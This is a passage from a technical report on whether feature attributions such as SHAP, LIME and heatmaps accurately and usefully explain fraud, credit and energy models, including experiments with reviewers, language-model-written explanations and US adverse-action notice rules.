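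The tools all explained the same models, so differences between models could not have caused any disagreement between tools. Agreement proves less, because any number of complete methods would give the applicant in the income table a zero without showing what a pay rise would do. FinRegLab's conclusion that these tools "hold promise" therefore doesn't establish that the reasons in a particular applicant's letter are accurate, especially at a lender whose model was not in the study.

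### The score, the decision and the cause

For the transformer, the evidence best supports the claim about the score. "Inspections: +25" is a true statement about the model if the program calculated it exactly and the file records the baseline and how the program removed inputs. Researchers still disagree about how to remove inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent removal for almost all uses. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional removal in risk management, to avoid impossible cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation, and an exact comparison with a named baseline seems to be one. Even the claim about the score depends on the good faith of the model's owner, who can make its explanations misleading,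 as work cited by Günther and colleagues shows.

The attribution does not establish the claim about the decision, so the engineer has to rerun the model, perhaps with one inspection on record instead of four. If the score falls from 70 to 40, she knows that the model would not have flagged the transformer with that history and that the change lowered the score by 30 points, not 25. This result applies only to that replacement value, with everything else about the transformer unchanged.

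Neither the attribution nor the rerun shows what makes transformers fail. If the company had cancelled three of the inspections, the model would have cleared the transformer, but the transformer would have been no safer and possibly less safe. To find causes, engineers have to study transformers, for instance by opening failed ones or comparing similar units maintained differently. *Causal Shapley values*, which *Null importance* describes, are meant to bring such knowledge into the attribution. They set v to the output expected if somebody intervened on an input, which requires assumptions about how the inputs affect one another. Even then, they describe only how the model's prediction would respond to the intervention. Whether the transformer would respond the same way depends on whether the model has learned the real causes of failure, and a model can predict failures well without learning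 them.

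## Would another method, baseline or run give different reasons?

Even a true statement about a score, such as "inspections: +25", depends on choices made before the calculation. The same case might get a different leading reason with other reference data, another method, a new random draw or a retrained model.

### The baseline

The made-up fraud score, 10 + 30A + 20B + 40AB, gave the new payee (A) 50 points and the large amount (B) 40 when the baseline was a payment with neither feature. Suppose the bank now compares the same transfer with payments from newly opened accounts. Eighty percent of these go to new payees, because the customers have hardly paid anyone yet, and 10 percent are unusually large, regardless of the payee. Their average score is

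10 + 30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 39.2

which leaves 60.8 points to divide. Fixing only the payee raises the expected score to 46, and fixing only the amount raises it to 86.

| Order | New payee adds | Large amount adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payee first | 6.8 | 54 |
| Amount first | 14 | 46.8 |
| Average | 10.4 | 50.4 |

The leading reason is now the amount, although the model and the transfer are the same as before. In general, if a proportion p of the reference payments go to new payees and a proportion q are large, and the two are independent,

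payee's share = (1 − p) × (50 + 20q)

amount's share = (1 − q) × (40 + 20p)

When q is 10 percent, the amount ranks first once p exceeds about 23 percent, so the bank could reverse the order without using unusual reference data.

Engineers who look for unusual electricity use face the same choice. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger trained ten kinds of neural network to forecast hourly consumption at a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office. They flagged an hour if the forecast error fell far outside the usual range. Each forecast used ten inputs over the previous 48 hours, so each explanation had to cover 480 values. For reference data, they used the 100 stretches of training data most similar to each flagged case rather than a random selection, giving more weight to the inputs that mattered most overall.

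For one flagged hour, the network forecast 1.60 and the home used 4.75. The month and other calendar inputs had the largest shares of the forecast when it was compared with random reference data, but past consumption and the weather had the largest shares when it was compared with similar stretches. The second comparison seems more useful to an engineer, who already knows what month it is. In both cases the shares divide the forecast of 1.60, so they can help explain why the network expected so little, but not why the home used so much.

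Across five buildings and five explanation methods, using baselines similar to the flagged hour reduced the variability of attributions between flagged hours by 38 percent on average. The reductions ranged from 4.2 percent for LIME at the shop to 80.3 percent for one version of SHAP at the factory, and 15 of the 25 were statistically significant. These figures don't measure variability between repeated runs for the same hour. Lower variability isn't necessarily better, since different faults may need different explanations. Part of the reduction may also occur because a baseline closer to the flagged hour leaves a smaller difference to divide among the features.

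### Correlated inputs

Whatever reference data the bank picks, it must also choose between independent and conditional removal of inputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call the treatment of absent inputs a modelling decision, so drawing more samples won't settle the choice.

Suppose half of a lender's 100 past applicants had nearly used up their card limits, half had missed a payment, and 90 had either both features or neither. One model scores an applicant 100 for high card use and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for a missed payment. An applicant with both features scores 100 on either model, 50 more than the average.

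| Removal | First model: card use, missed payment | Second model: card use, missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50, 0 | 0, 50 |
| Conditional | 30, 20 | 20, 30 |

Independent removal shows which column each model used, the information a refusal letter needs. Conditional removal shows how much knowing a fact about the applicant changes the expected score. Its results differ less between the two models, which may suit a lender that wants reasons to stay similar after retraining. But it also partly hides a switch from one column to the other, which an auditor may want to know about.

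### The method

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

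Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, SHAP gave the Sunday transfer 210 points for the new payee, 150 for the amount, 130 for the late hour and −30 for the familiar phone. Suppose LIME gives it 240 for the payee, 170 for the hour, 160 for the amount and +20 for the phone.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs on both top-three lists | 3 of 3 |
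| Rank agreement | Inputs on both lists in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Inputs on both lists with the same sign | 3 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Inputs on both lists with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same relative order | 5 of 6 |

None of these measures captures the methods' disagreement about the phone, because the phone isn't in the top three and the last two measures ignore signs. If the screen showed only two reasons, feature agreement would drop to one in two.

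"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. It does not test LRP or Grad-CAM. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in several cases. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their records have 20 inputs rather than seven, which can be ordered in many more ways. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

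Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the results to stabilize, and their Shapley values for the defendants were exact. Random sampling therefore probably explains little of the disagreement, which comes mostly from methods measuring different things.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time and one of the gradient methods only 7.0 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition are judging plausibility, so they may discard the explanation that exposes a faulty model.

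Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline finding that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

Later work on credit data also finds disagreement, particularly about order. Pratama and Tseng ranked the inputs of a credit model by overall importance under SHAP and LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, but the agreement on their order was weak and not statistically significant. LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even on the direction of an input's effect, and suggests that this may happen where inputs interact or data are scarce.

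*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives one reason for the difference. LIME's coefficient is a slope, and the constant in its fitted model can absorb a general rise or fall in the score. When the researchers grouped ages into bands, changes in SHAP's attribution to age correlated with changes in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME.

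### The run

LIME also varies more between runs. In the same study, its attributions for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Each run draws new altered copies of the case and gets new coefficients, so an input that only just made the list of reasons may drop off it. According to the study, LIME may look robust to a change in the data only because this noise hides the effect.

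SHAP's sampling versions can also give different reasons from run to run. Hwang and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and recalculated its explanations five times, usually with a different set of 100 reference cases. In one example, a model rejects a German loan applicant with high confidence. The top reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and savings, the checking account and credit history in another.

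The leading reason changed most often for a transformer network trained on *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset with ten inputs for each borrower. The leading input differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs for the same borrower. The reasons for the German loans were much more stable, and the usual leading input ranked first in about 96 percent of runs.

Ten inputs make only 1,024 combinations, and the calculation could cover all of them. Most of the variation for these borrowers therefore probably came from the choice of reference cases, so each rerun slightly changed the baseline. Such changes can alter the order of the reasons, as the fraud score shows. If 20 percent of all payments go to new payees, 10 percent are large, and the two are independent, the correct shares are 41.6 for the payee and 39.6 for the amount. With a random sample of 100 payments as the baseline,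 the amount would rank first about a quarter of the time, compared with about 3 percent of the time for a sample of 1,000.

Explanations can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. On the *Give Me Some Credit* data, explanations for confident predictions sometimes varied more than those for borderline ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions were small and close together, so slight changes could reorder them.

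Straight-line distance can miss such changes. Hwang and colleagues set thresholds using randomised explanations and checked whether the differences between runs exceeded them. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold for straight-line distance, but on this dataset between 10 and 65 percent of pairs exceeded the threshold for changes in the top three inputs, depending on the model and the sampling method. The sensitivity test described earlier uses straight-line distance, so a bank that relies on that test should also compare the rankings.

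### The model

When a bank retrains a model, the new version may give different reasons even if it is no more accurate. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* tested this using data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts from 2005, training 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, the researchers ranked 79 inputs by their total absolute SHAP values.

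The strongest and weakest inputs hardly changed rank across the 100 models. The credit limit came first in 96 and second in the other four. An eight-month payment delay in April came last in all 100, which is unsurprising because only two accounts had such a delay. Inputs in the middle were much less stable. The use of revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

Overall agreement was still very high, with a Kendall's W of 0.9775. The formula is

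W = 12S / [ m² × (n³ − n) ]

where m is the number of models and n is the number of inputs. To get S, the researchers added up each input's ranks over all the models, subtracted the average total, and summed the squares of the results. Squaring gives most of the weight to inputs that are always near the top or bottom. With 79 inputs, the middle rank is 40. The credit limit is about 39 places away from it, while the six least consistent inputs had average ranks only 3 to 16 places away. The credit limit therefore adds about six times as much to S as even the furthest of those six. A bank can't conclude from a high W that every reason is stable.

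The study recommends extra scrutiny before a lender cites an input with an unstable rank in a letter to a customer. But the study ranks inputs by their importance to the whole model, and an input that ranks 30th overall may be the main reason for refusing one applicant. The study did not measure how often the reasons for an individual decision changed.

The card-use and missed-payment models show how equally accurate models can lead to different reasons for the same applicant. Suppose that, of 100 past applicants, all 45 with both high card use and a missed payment defaulted, and none of the 45 with neither did. Two of the five with only high card use defaulted, as did two of the five with only a missed payment. Each model is then wrong about five applicants, so the data give no grounds for preferring either. For a new applicant with both features, a correct explanation of one model would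 give her card use as the reason, and a correct explanation of the other would give her missed payment.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values from four kinds of tree model and logistic regression on 24 public datasets, using only cases in which all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer. The average rank correlation between SHAP values was 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. In 76.8 percent of all pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three inputs.

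Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the kind of model, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Accuracy differed slightly, at 82.7 percent for XGBoost and 79.2 percent for logistic regression. The study also used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In a control experiment, XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical rankings, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the seeds probably produced the same model each time.

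The main source of variation depends on the case. The reasons varied less across Pratama and Tseng's five models than between SHAP and LIME, and all five models had the loan grade and the loan's size relative to income among their top three reasons. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the reasons more on small datasets, while rerunning the explanation changed them more on large ones.

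### Fixing the question and storing the run

Defenders of attributions can reply that much of this variation comes from not specifying what a decision should be compared with. A fraud analyst probably wants to compare a payment with ordinary payments by similar customers, and an engineer wants to compare an hour with similar hours. A refused applicant may want a comparison with people who were approved, although the official commentary on American credit rules describes more than one acceptable comparison group. Fixing one comparison for each use is a good answer to the baseline problem if the reference sample is large enough, but the computation can be slow. One run over 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per borrower.

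A bank could also show only the reasons that several methods share. Pratama and Tseng's results support this for the list of inputs but not for their order, so the bank should not rank the shared reasons. This approach may also omit useful reasons. For the Sunday transfer, the top two reasons under SHAP and LIME share only the new payee, so the analyst would not see the amount or the hour. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, but agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

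Hwang and colleagues would instead report how the reasons vary over several runs. An analyst might read that the new payee was the top reason in seven of ten runs, so she would know not to treat it as the only lead. Thackshanaramana proposes a similar check across models, which averages the rank correlations between their explanations for one case. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four others 89.2 percent of the time when the four models' average was above 0.7, and 34.1 percent of the time when it was below 0.5. The bank needs several trained models for this check, and Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

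Storing the random seed in the audit trail may not be enough to reproduce an explanation, because Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed for sampling combinations had no effect in some of their tests. The bank should periodically recalculate some old explanations to check that the numbers match.

### Why a repeatable answer may still be wrong

Hwang and colleagues also tested a popular way of making SHAP more stable, which replaces the reference data with a small set of weighted cluster centres. Repeated runs then agreed much better, so a bank that tested only repeatability would have chosen this method. But on the *Give Me Some Credit* data, the top three inputs often differed from those that SHAP gave with the full reference data. For a decision tree, the difference exceeded the threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent when the reference data was 100 randomly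 chosen borrowers.

A compressed baseline defines a different quantity, which the clusters may measure well, so Hwang and colleagues don't simply call this an error. The compressed baseline would still mislead an analyst who thinks she is comparing a borrower with real borrowers.

A repeatable attribution can accurately describe a bad model. For the Spanish utility's first model, an exact calculation with a fixed baseline would have attributed the same 25,000 kWh to a failed visit every time, but the company would still have had no good reason to send a technician.

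## Do attributions help the person who reviews the flag?

An attribution can describe the model correctly and be the same on every run without affecting the reviewer's decision. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give reviewers realistic cases with and without the attribution.

Attributions could help the reviewer decide correctly more often, make equally good decisions in less time, or catch more of the model's errors. They could also make her confidence more accurate, so that she is sure of the decisions she gets right and doubtful about the rest. How much she likes the explanations is a separate measure, since it can rise without her decisions improving.

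The test also has to separate the effect of the attribution from the effect of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which five anaesthetists tried to identify patients at risk of low blood oxygen, with and without a system that showed both a risk prediction and SHAP values. The doctors did better with the system, but the prediction alone might have produced the whole gain.

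### Two experiments with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) made this separation at the online merchant described earlier. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past purchases. They saw only the purchase data for the first 200, the data and the score for the next 200, and the data, the score and an explanation for the other 900. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models.

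| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

Seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the explanations and the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later called the recovery statistically significant.

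Amarasinghe's team, which included several of the same researchers, changed the first experiment's design because it didn't match the analysts' job. Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in the merchant's real review queue, so analysts who expected the usual rate would have let too many through. They also couldn't escalate a purchase, as they normally could. Accuracy was a poor measure because it doesn't account for the value of a purchase and treats missing a fraud and blocking a legitimate customer as equally bad. At the real fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would be 85 percent accurate.

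The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. With the researchers' settings, it is

regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked honest purchases) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

An honest purchase counts as four times its value because they assumed that the customer would later spend another three times that amount. They also assumed that blocking the customer loses the sale half the time and all the future spending a tenth of the time, for an average loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase value. Blocking an honest $100 purchase therefore costs $80, while missing a $100 fraud costs $300.

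The same three analysts reviewed 500 purchases they had not seen before in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were placebos, one showing randomly chosen inputs as the explanation and the other showing irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of the internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
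| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score saved time, mostly because the analysts escalated fewer purchases. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalation, so the fall in the escalation rate from 5.9 to 2.2 percent would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter to the score made the analysts significantly slower. None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught, and the placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

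This is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out smaller effects. The drop of about ten percentage points in fraud caught amounts to only about eight cases, since each condition contained about 75 frauds. The order of the conditions also matters, because the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the box on the screen.

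The analysts still became more confident. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP and 36 percent with LIME, which had the highest regret. In the first experiment, the same analysts had liked LIME least, probably because it gave nearly the same reasons each time, with one input appearing in 90 percent of its explanations. A bank that asked these analysts which method to use could have got a different answer each year, and neither answer would have shown which method improved their work.

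### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Heatmaps did much better in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either a quality score alone or the score with a heatmap of the suspected defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

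They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items passed and the share of bad items caught. Someone who approves everything scores only 50 percent.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
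| Correct AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Neither group took longer with the heatmaps. The factory workers improved on every measure that matters to an inspector, and nearly three-quarters of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI system alone. The radiologists improved by raising fewer false alarms. They didn't find more lesions, and they overruled slightly fewer of the system's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps help experts both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, but only the factory results support the claim about overruling wrong predictions.

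Both experiments provide little evidence on wrong predictions. The accuracy figures imply that the system made only about five mistakes in each set of images, so the radiologists' seven-point drop amounts to about one image for every three radiologists. The experiments also had no placebo, such as a heatmap over a random part of the board, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from looking more carefully at any marked spot.

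### Why the results might differ

The most important difference is probably how easily the reviewer can use the attribution to check the flag. If a heatmap marks an empty space on a circuit board, the worker can look there and see that a component is missing. If SHAP lists "new payee", the analyst can confirm that the payee is new, but she still doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent. To find out, she needs information that isn't on the screen, for example from a call to the customer.

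A heatmap also shortens a search. The factory workers had about ten seconds for each board, and a faulty part may be small. The fraud analysts had to read six extra lines about data already in front of them. In interviews, they said the explanations directed their attention, but they suggested changing the screen to make the relevant fields stand out. That might provide the same guidance without the extra reading.

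The predictions also differed in quality. The factory system had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent, so a worker who understood its warnings had a lot to gain. The merchant's analysts mostly saw purchases for which the model's prediction was uncertain. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was using the same signals as the analysts, in which case an explanation of its score would add little to what they already knew.

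If this account is right, a heatmap of a cracked insulator should help an energy company more than a list of reasons for visiting a household. The inspector can see the crack in the photograph, but the reviewer of a meter flag can't see whether someone has tampered with the meter. The heatmap must still mark the right place. The factory's maps showed how a board differed from a faultless one, which is closer to locating a defect than explaining a class score, as Grad-CAM does. An engineer might do worse with the poorly placed maps of voltage faults described earlier than with no maps.

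Medical research also suggests that whether explanations help depends on the task and the design. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found mostly positive results in 76 of 87 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. Explanations and statements of uncertainty, which featured in 53 studies, had both good and bad effects.

### Consumers and credit decisions

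Refused applicants also review decisions, since they have to judge whether to challenge them. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement with 8,860 British adults in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA. Each participant saw five imaginary credit applications and decided whether to accept or challenge each outcome, earning money for correct answers. Some outcomes were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was faulty.

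Each participant was randomly assigned one of four explanations. One described all the data available to the algorithm, and another named only the inputs that mattered to the decision. A third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

The description of all the data led to the best judgements on average. It helped people notice when the algorithm had failed to use a relevant fact, which is hard to see from a list of the inputs it did use. But it made them worse at spotting incorrect data. People who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident about judging its decisions, but judged them worse on average.

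Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The extra information may make the error harder to notice, or it may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule when they should ask whether the rule makes sense. An applicant who reads "we refuse anyone with more than two missed payments" and counts three on her file may accept the refusal, even if she missed all three during a month in hospital.

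The experiment used a simplified algorithm, imaginary applicants and no SHAP values, so it can't show how well real refusal letters work. But it gives lenders a reason to test their letters by planting errors and counting how many people find them, because asking people whether a letter was helpful could lead them to choose the wrong version.

### How a good reason can support a wrong flag

*Over-reliance* means following a model's output when it is wrong. A plausible attribution can encourage this because it looks like further evidence. The analyst sees a score of 580 for the Sunday transfer, followed by a new payee, a large amount and a late hour. All of this information is true, but the score already includes those three facts. She may count them again as support for the score, which would make her too sure that the transfer is fraudulent.

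An attribution also can't include information that the model wasn't given. "Consumption fell by 69 percent" is a faithful and sensible reason for flagging the flat, but it may stop the reviewer from asking whether anyone still lives there.

How much harm this does depends on how often the model is right:

share of correct decisions = p × (correct outputs followed) + (1 − p) × (wrong outputs overruled)

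Here p is the share of outputs that are correct, which was about 0.9 for the radiologists. Their rates in the table give 70.9 percent correct decisions with the score alone and 79.0 percent with heatmaps, so their greater willingness to follow the system improved their decisions. Suppose analysts had the same rates in a queue where only 15 percent of the flags were real frauds, and treated every flag as the model's claim of fraud. Adding heatmaps would then lower their share of correct decisions from 59.9 to 55.5 percent. Making people more willing to agree with the system is therefore riskiest where most flags are false, as they are in much fraud and meter work.

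The merchant's analysts did not show this pattern. They rejected fewer purchases when they had explanations, even placebo ones, so their content probably wasn't the cause. A company can't assume that over-reliance will occur, so it is a risk to measure in each setting.

Senoner and colleagues list remedies from earlier research. Companies can describe how the algorithm works, let users adjust it, or let them combine its forecast with their own. They can also use "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a recommendation before they accept it. In a fraud team, the analyst might have to record her own view of the payment before the score and reasons appear. The screen could also show reasons against the flag, such as the familiar phone, and a fact she has to check outside the model.

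These steps take time, so a bank could reserve them for payments where a mistake would be expensive. It could also mix old cases with known outcomes into the queue and record how often analysts follow correct flags and, separately, how often they overrule wrong ones. If the bank combined the two rates into a single accuracy figure, a gain in one could offset a loss in the other.

### Explanations written by language models

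Some developers pass SHAP values to a language model and have it write the reasons in sentences. Pratama and Tseng cite research in which readers preferred such text to tables of attributions. This preference makes errors more dangerous because a fluent but wrong reason may persuade a reviewer who would have questioned a column of numbers.

They audited one explanation from their own credit system in detail. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put her chance of default at 94 percent. The system averaged SHAP and LIME attributions and gave the four largest, with their signs, to phi-2, a small language model from 2023. Loan size had the largest attribution, at +0.33, and the next largest was +0.12.

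Phi-2's text omitted the size of the loan and listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership and business plans as raising the risk. According to the attributions, three of these four were wrong, because her age, income and plans had lowered the risk. Her age was also not among the four reasons supplied.

Pratama and Tseng think phi-2's general associations about credit overrode the numbers. That could explain why it described the business venture, which sounds risky, as a cause of the high risk, but not why it described the income that way, since a high income normally sounds safe. Phi-2 may instead have described every factor it mentioned as a cause of the high risk. One audited case can't settle this, and it gives no error rate, as they acknowledge.

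They propose three automatic checks on the finished text:

- Membership: every factor it names was among those supplied.
- Direction: it says "raises" or "lowers" where the attribution does.
- Coverage: it names the largest factor.

This explanation fails all three checks. If a text fails, the bank can use a fixed template instead. The checks are useful, but they would miss an invented motive added to a sentence that otherwise got the factors right, such as "the large amount suggests that the customer is under pressure".

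Larger models copy attributions far more reliably. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to return ranked lists of reasons unchanged, for 500 loans from each of two credit models. Only one of the 3,000 outputs contained an error. It referred to delinquencies in the past two months, but the input covered two years. The outputs listed only feature names, without sentences or the direction of each feature's effect, so this result doesn't rule out the kind of reversal that Pratama and Tseng found.

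The language models did badly when they had to work out the reasons themselves from the loan data and the predicted risk. The table shows how many of SHAP's top four inputs they named for an XGBoost model with 24 inputs:

| Language model | No examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

Picking four inputs at random would match 17 percent on average. Newer language models might guess better, but they would still be guessing, because the prompt doesn't show how the credit model combines its inputs. A bank therefore shouldn't ask a language model why its credit model refused someone without also supplying the attributions.

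In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) studied language models that themselves predict whether a borrower will repay. They prompted three small models to state whether each input helped or hurt the chance of repayment, then compared the answers with SHAP values calculated on 250 loans. All three models' answers listed a high ratio of debt to income as hurting the chance of repayment, but the SHAP values for Gemma 2 showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance. The answers about loan grade agreed with SHAP for all three models. AlMarri and colleagues discuss only these two inputs in detail and give no overall error rate.

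The mismatch doesn't prove that Gemma's stated reason was wrong. Each SHAP value came from only four random orders of the 21 inputs, with five cluster centres as the baseline. This limited the computation to about 440 runs of the language model per loan, but using so few orders makes the shares noisy, and Hwang and colleagues found that using cluster centres can change the leading reasons. Gemma's answer was also a general statement about debt, while SHAP describes particular loans against a particular baseline. Rerunning Gemma with only the debt ratio changed would test its stated reason more directly.

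When a language model only has to put given SHAP values into words, its text should be checked against those values, because the task is to reproduce them. Text that matches them perfectly still has all their weaknesses, including a badly chosen baseline. A match also doesn't show whether the text helps anyone, and none of these three studies had reviewers make decisions with it. A bank could test this by adding two conditions to an experiment like the one at the merchant, one with sentences based on the real attributions and one with equally fluent sentences about randomly chosen inputs.

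## Do attributions meet the legal duties to explain and keep records?

Whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions is a separate question from whether it meets the law's requirements. Explanations can be checked fairly precisely against the American rules on refused credit, because those rules describe what a reason must contain and how a lender may pick it from a scoring system. The European Union has separate laws on data protection, consumer credit and AI, and an explanation that satisfies the American rules may not satisfy them.

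### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), extends this duty to any *adverse action*, such as refusing an application, closing an account, worsening one customer's terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must supply them within 30 days.

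The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for an adverse decision. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score, so "your chance of default was 40 percent and our limit is 20" would not be sufficient.

Beyond that, the rules require little detail. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB's sample refusal form for scored applications lists four short reasons, including "type of occupation".

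The lender therefore doesn't have to show the applicant an attribution's numbers. It uses them only to choose which factors to name in the letter, so some of SHAP's faults matter less legally. For example, it makes no difference whether card use contributed 1.2 or 1.5 if the letter names it either way. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an attribution to income may not reveal whether a higher income would help, but a lender that lists only "income" makes no claim about that.

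Such a letter may comply without achieving what Congress wanted. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which applicants would benefit from learning, for example, that their finances were already over-extended. An applicant who reads "type of occupation" learns which fact counted against her but not what she could do about it.

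### Picking the reasons from a scoring system

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of picking reasons from a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. For the refused applicant on the scorecard described earlier, the two comparisons might look like this, with made-up averages:

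| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 25 | 52 | 27 | 43 | 18 |
| Card balances | 10 | 28 | 18 | 38 | 28 |
| Length of history | 20 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 4 |

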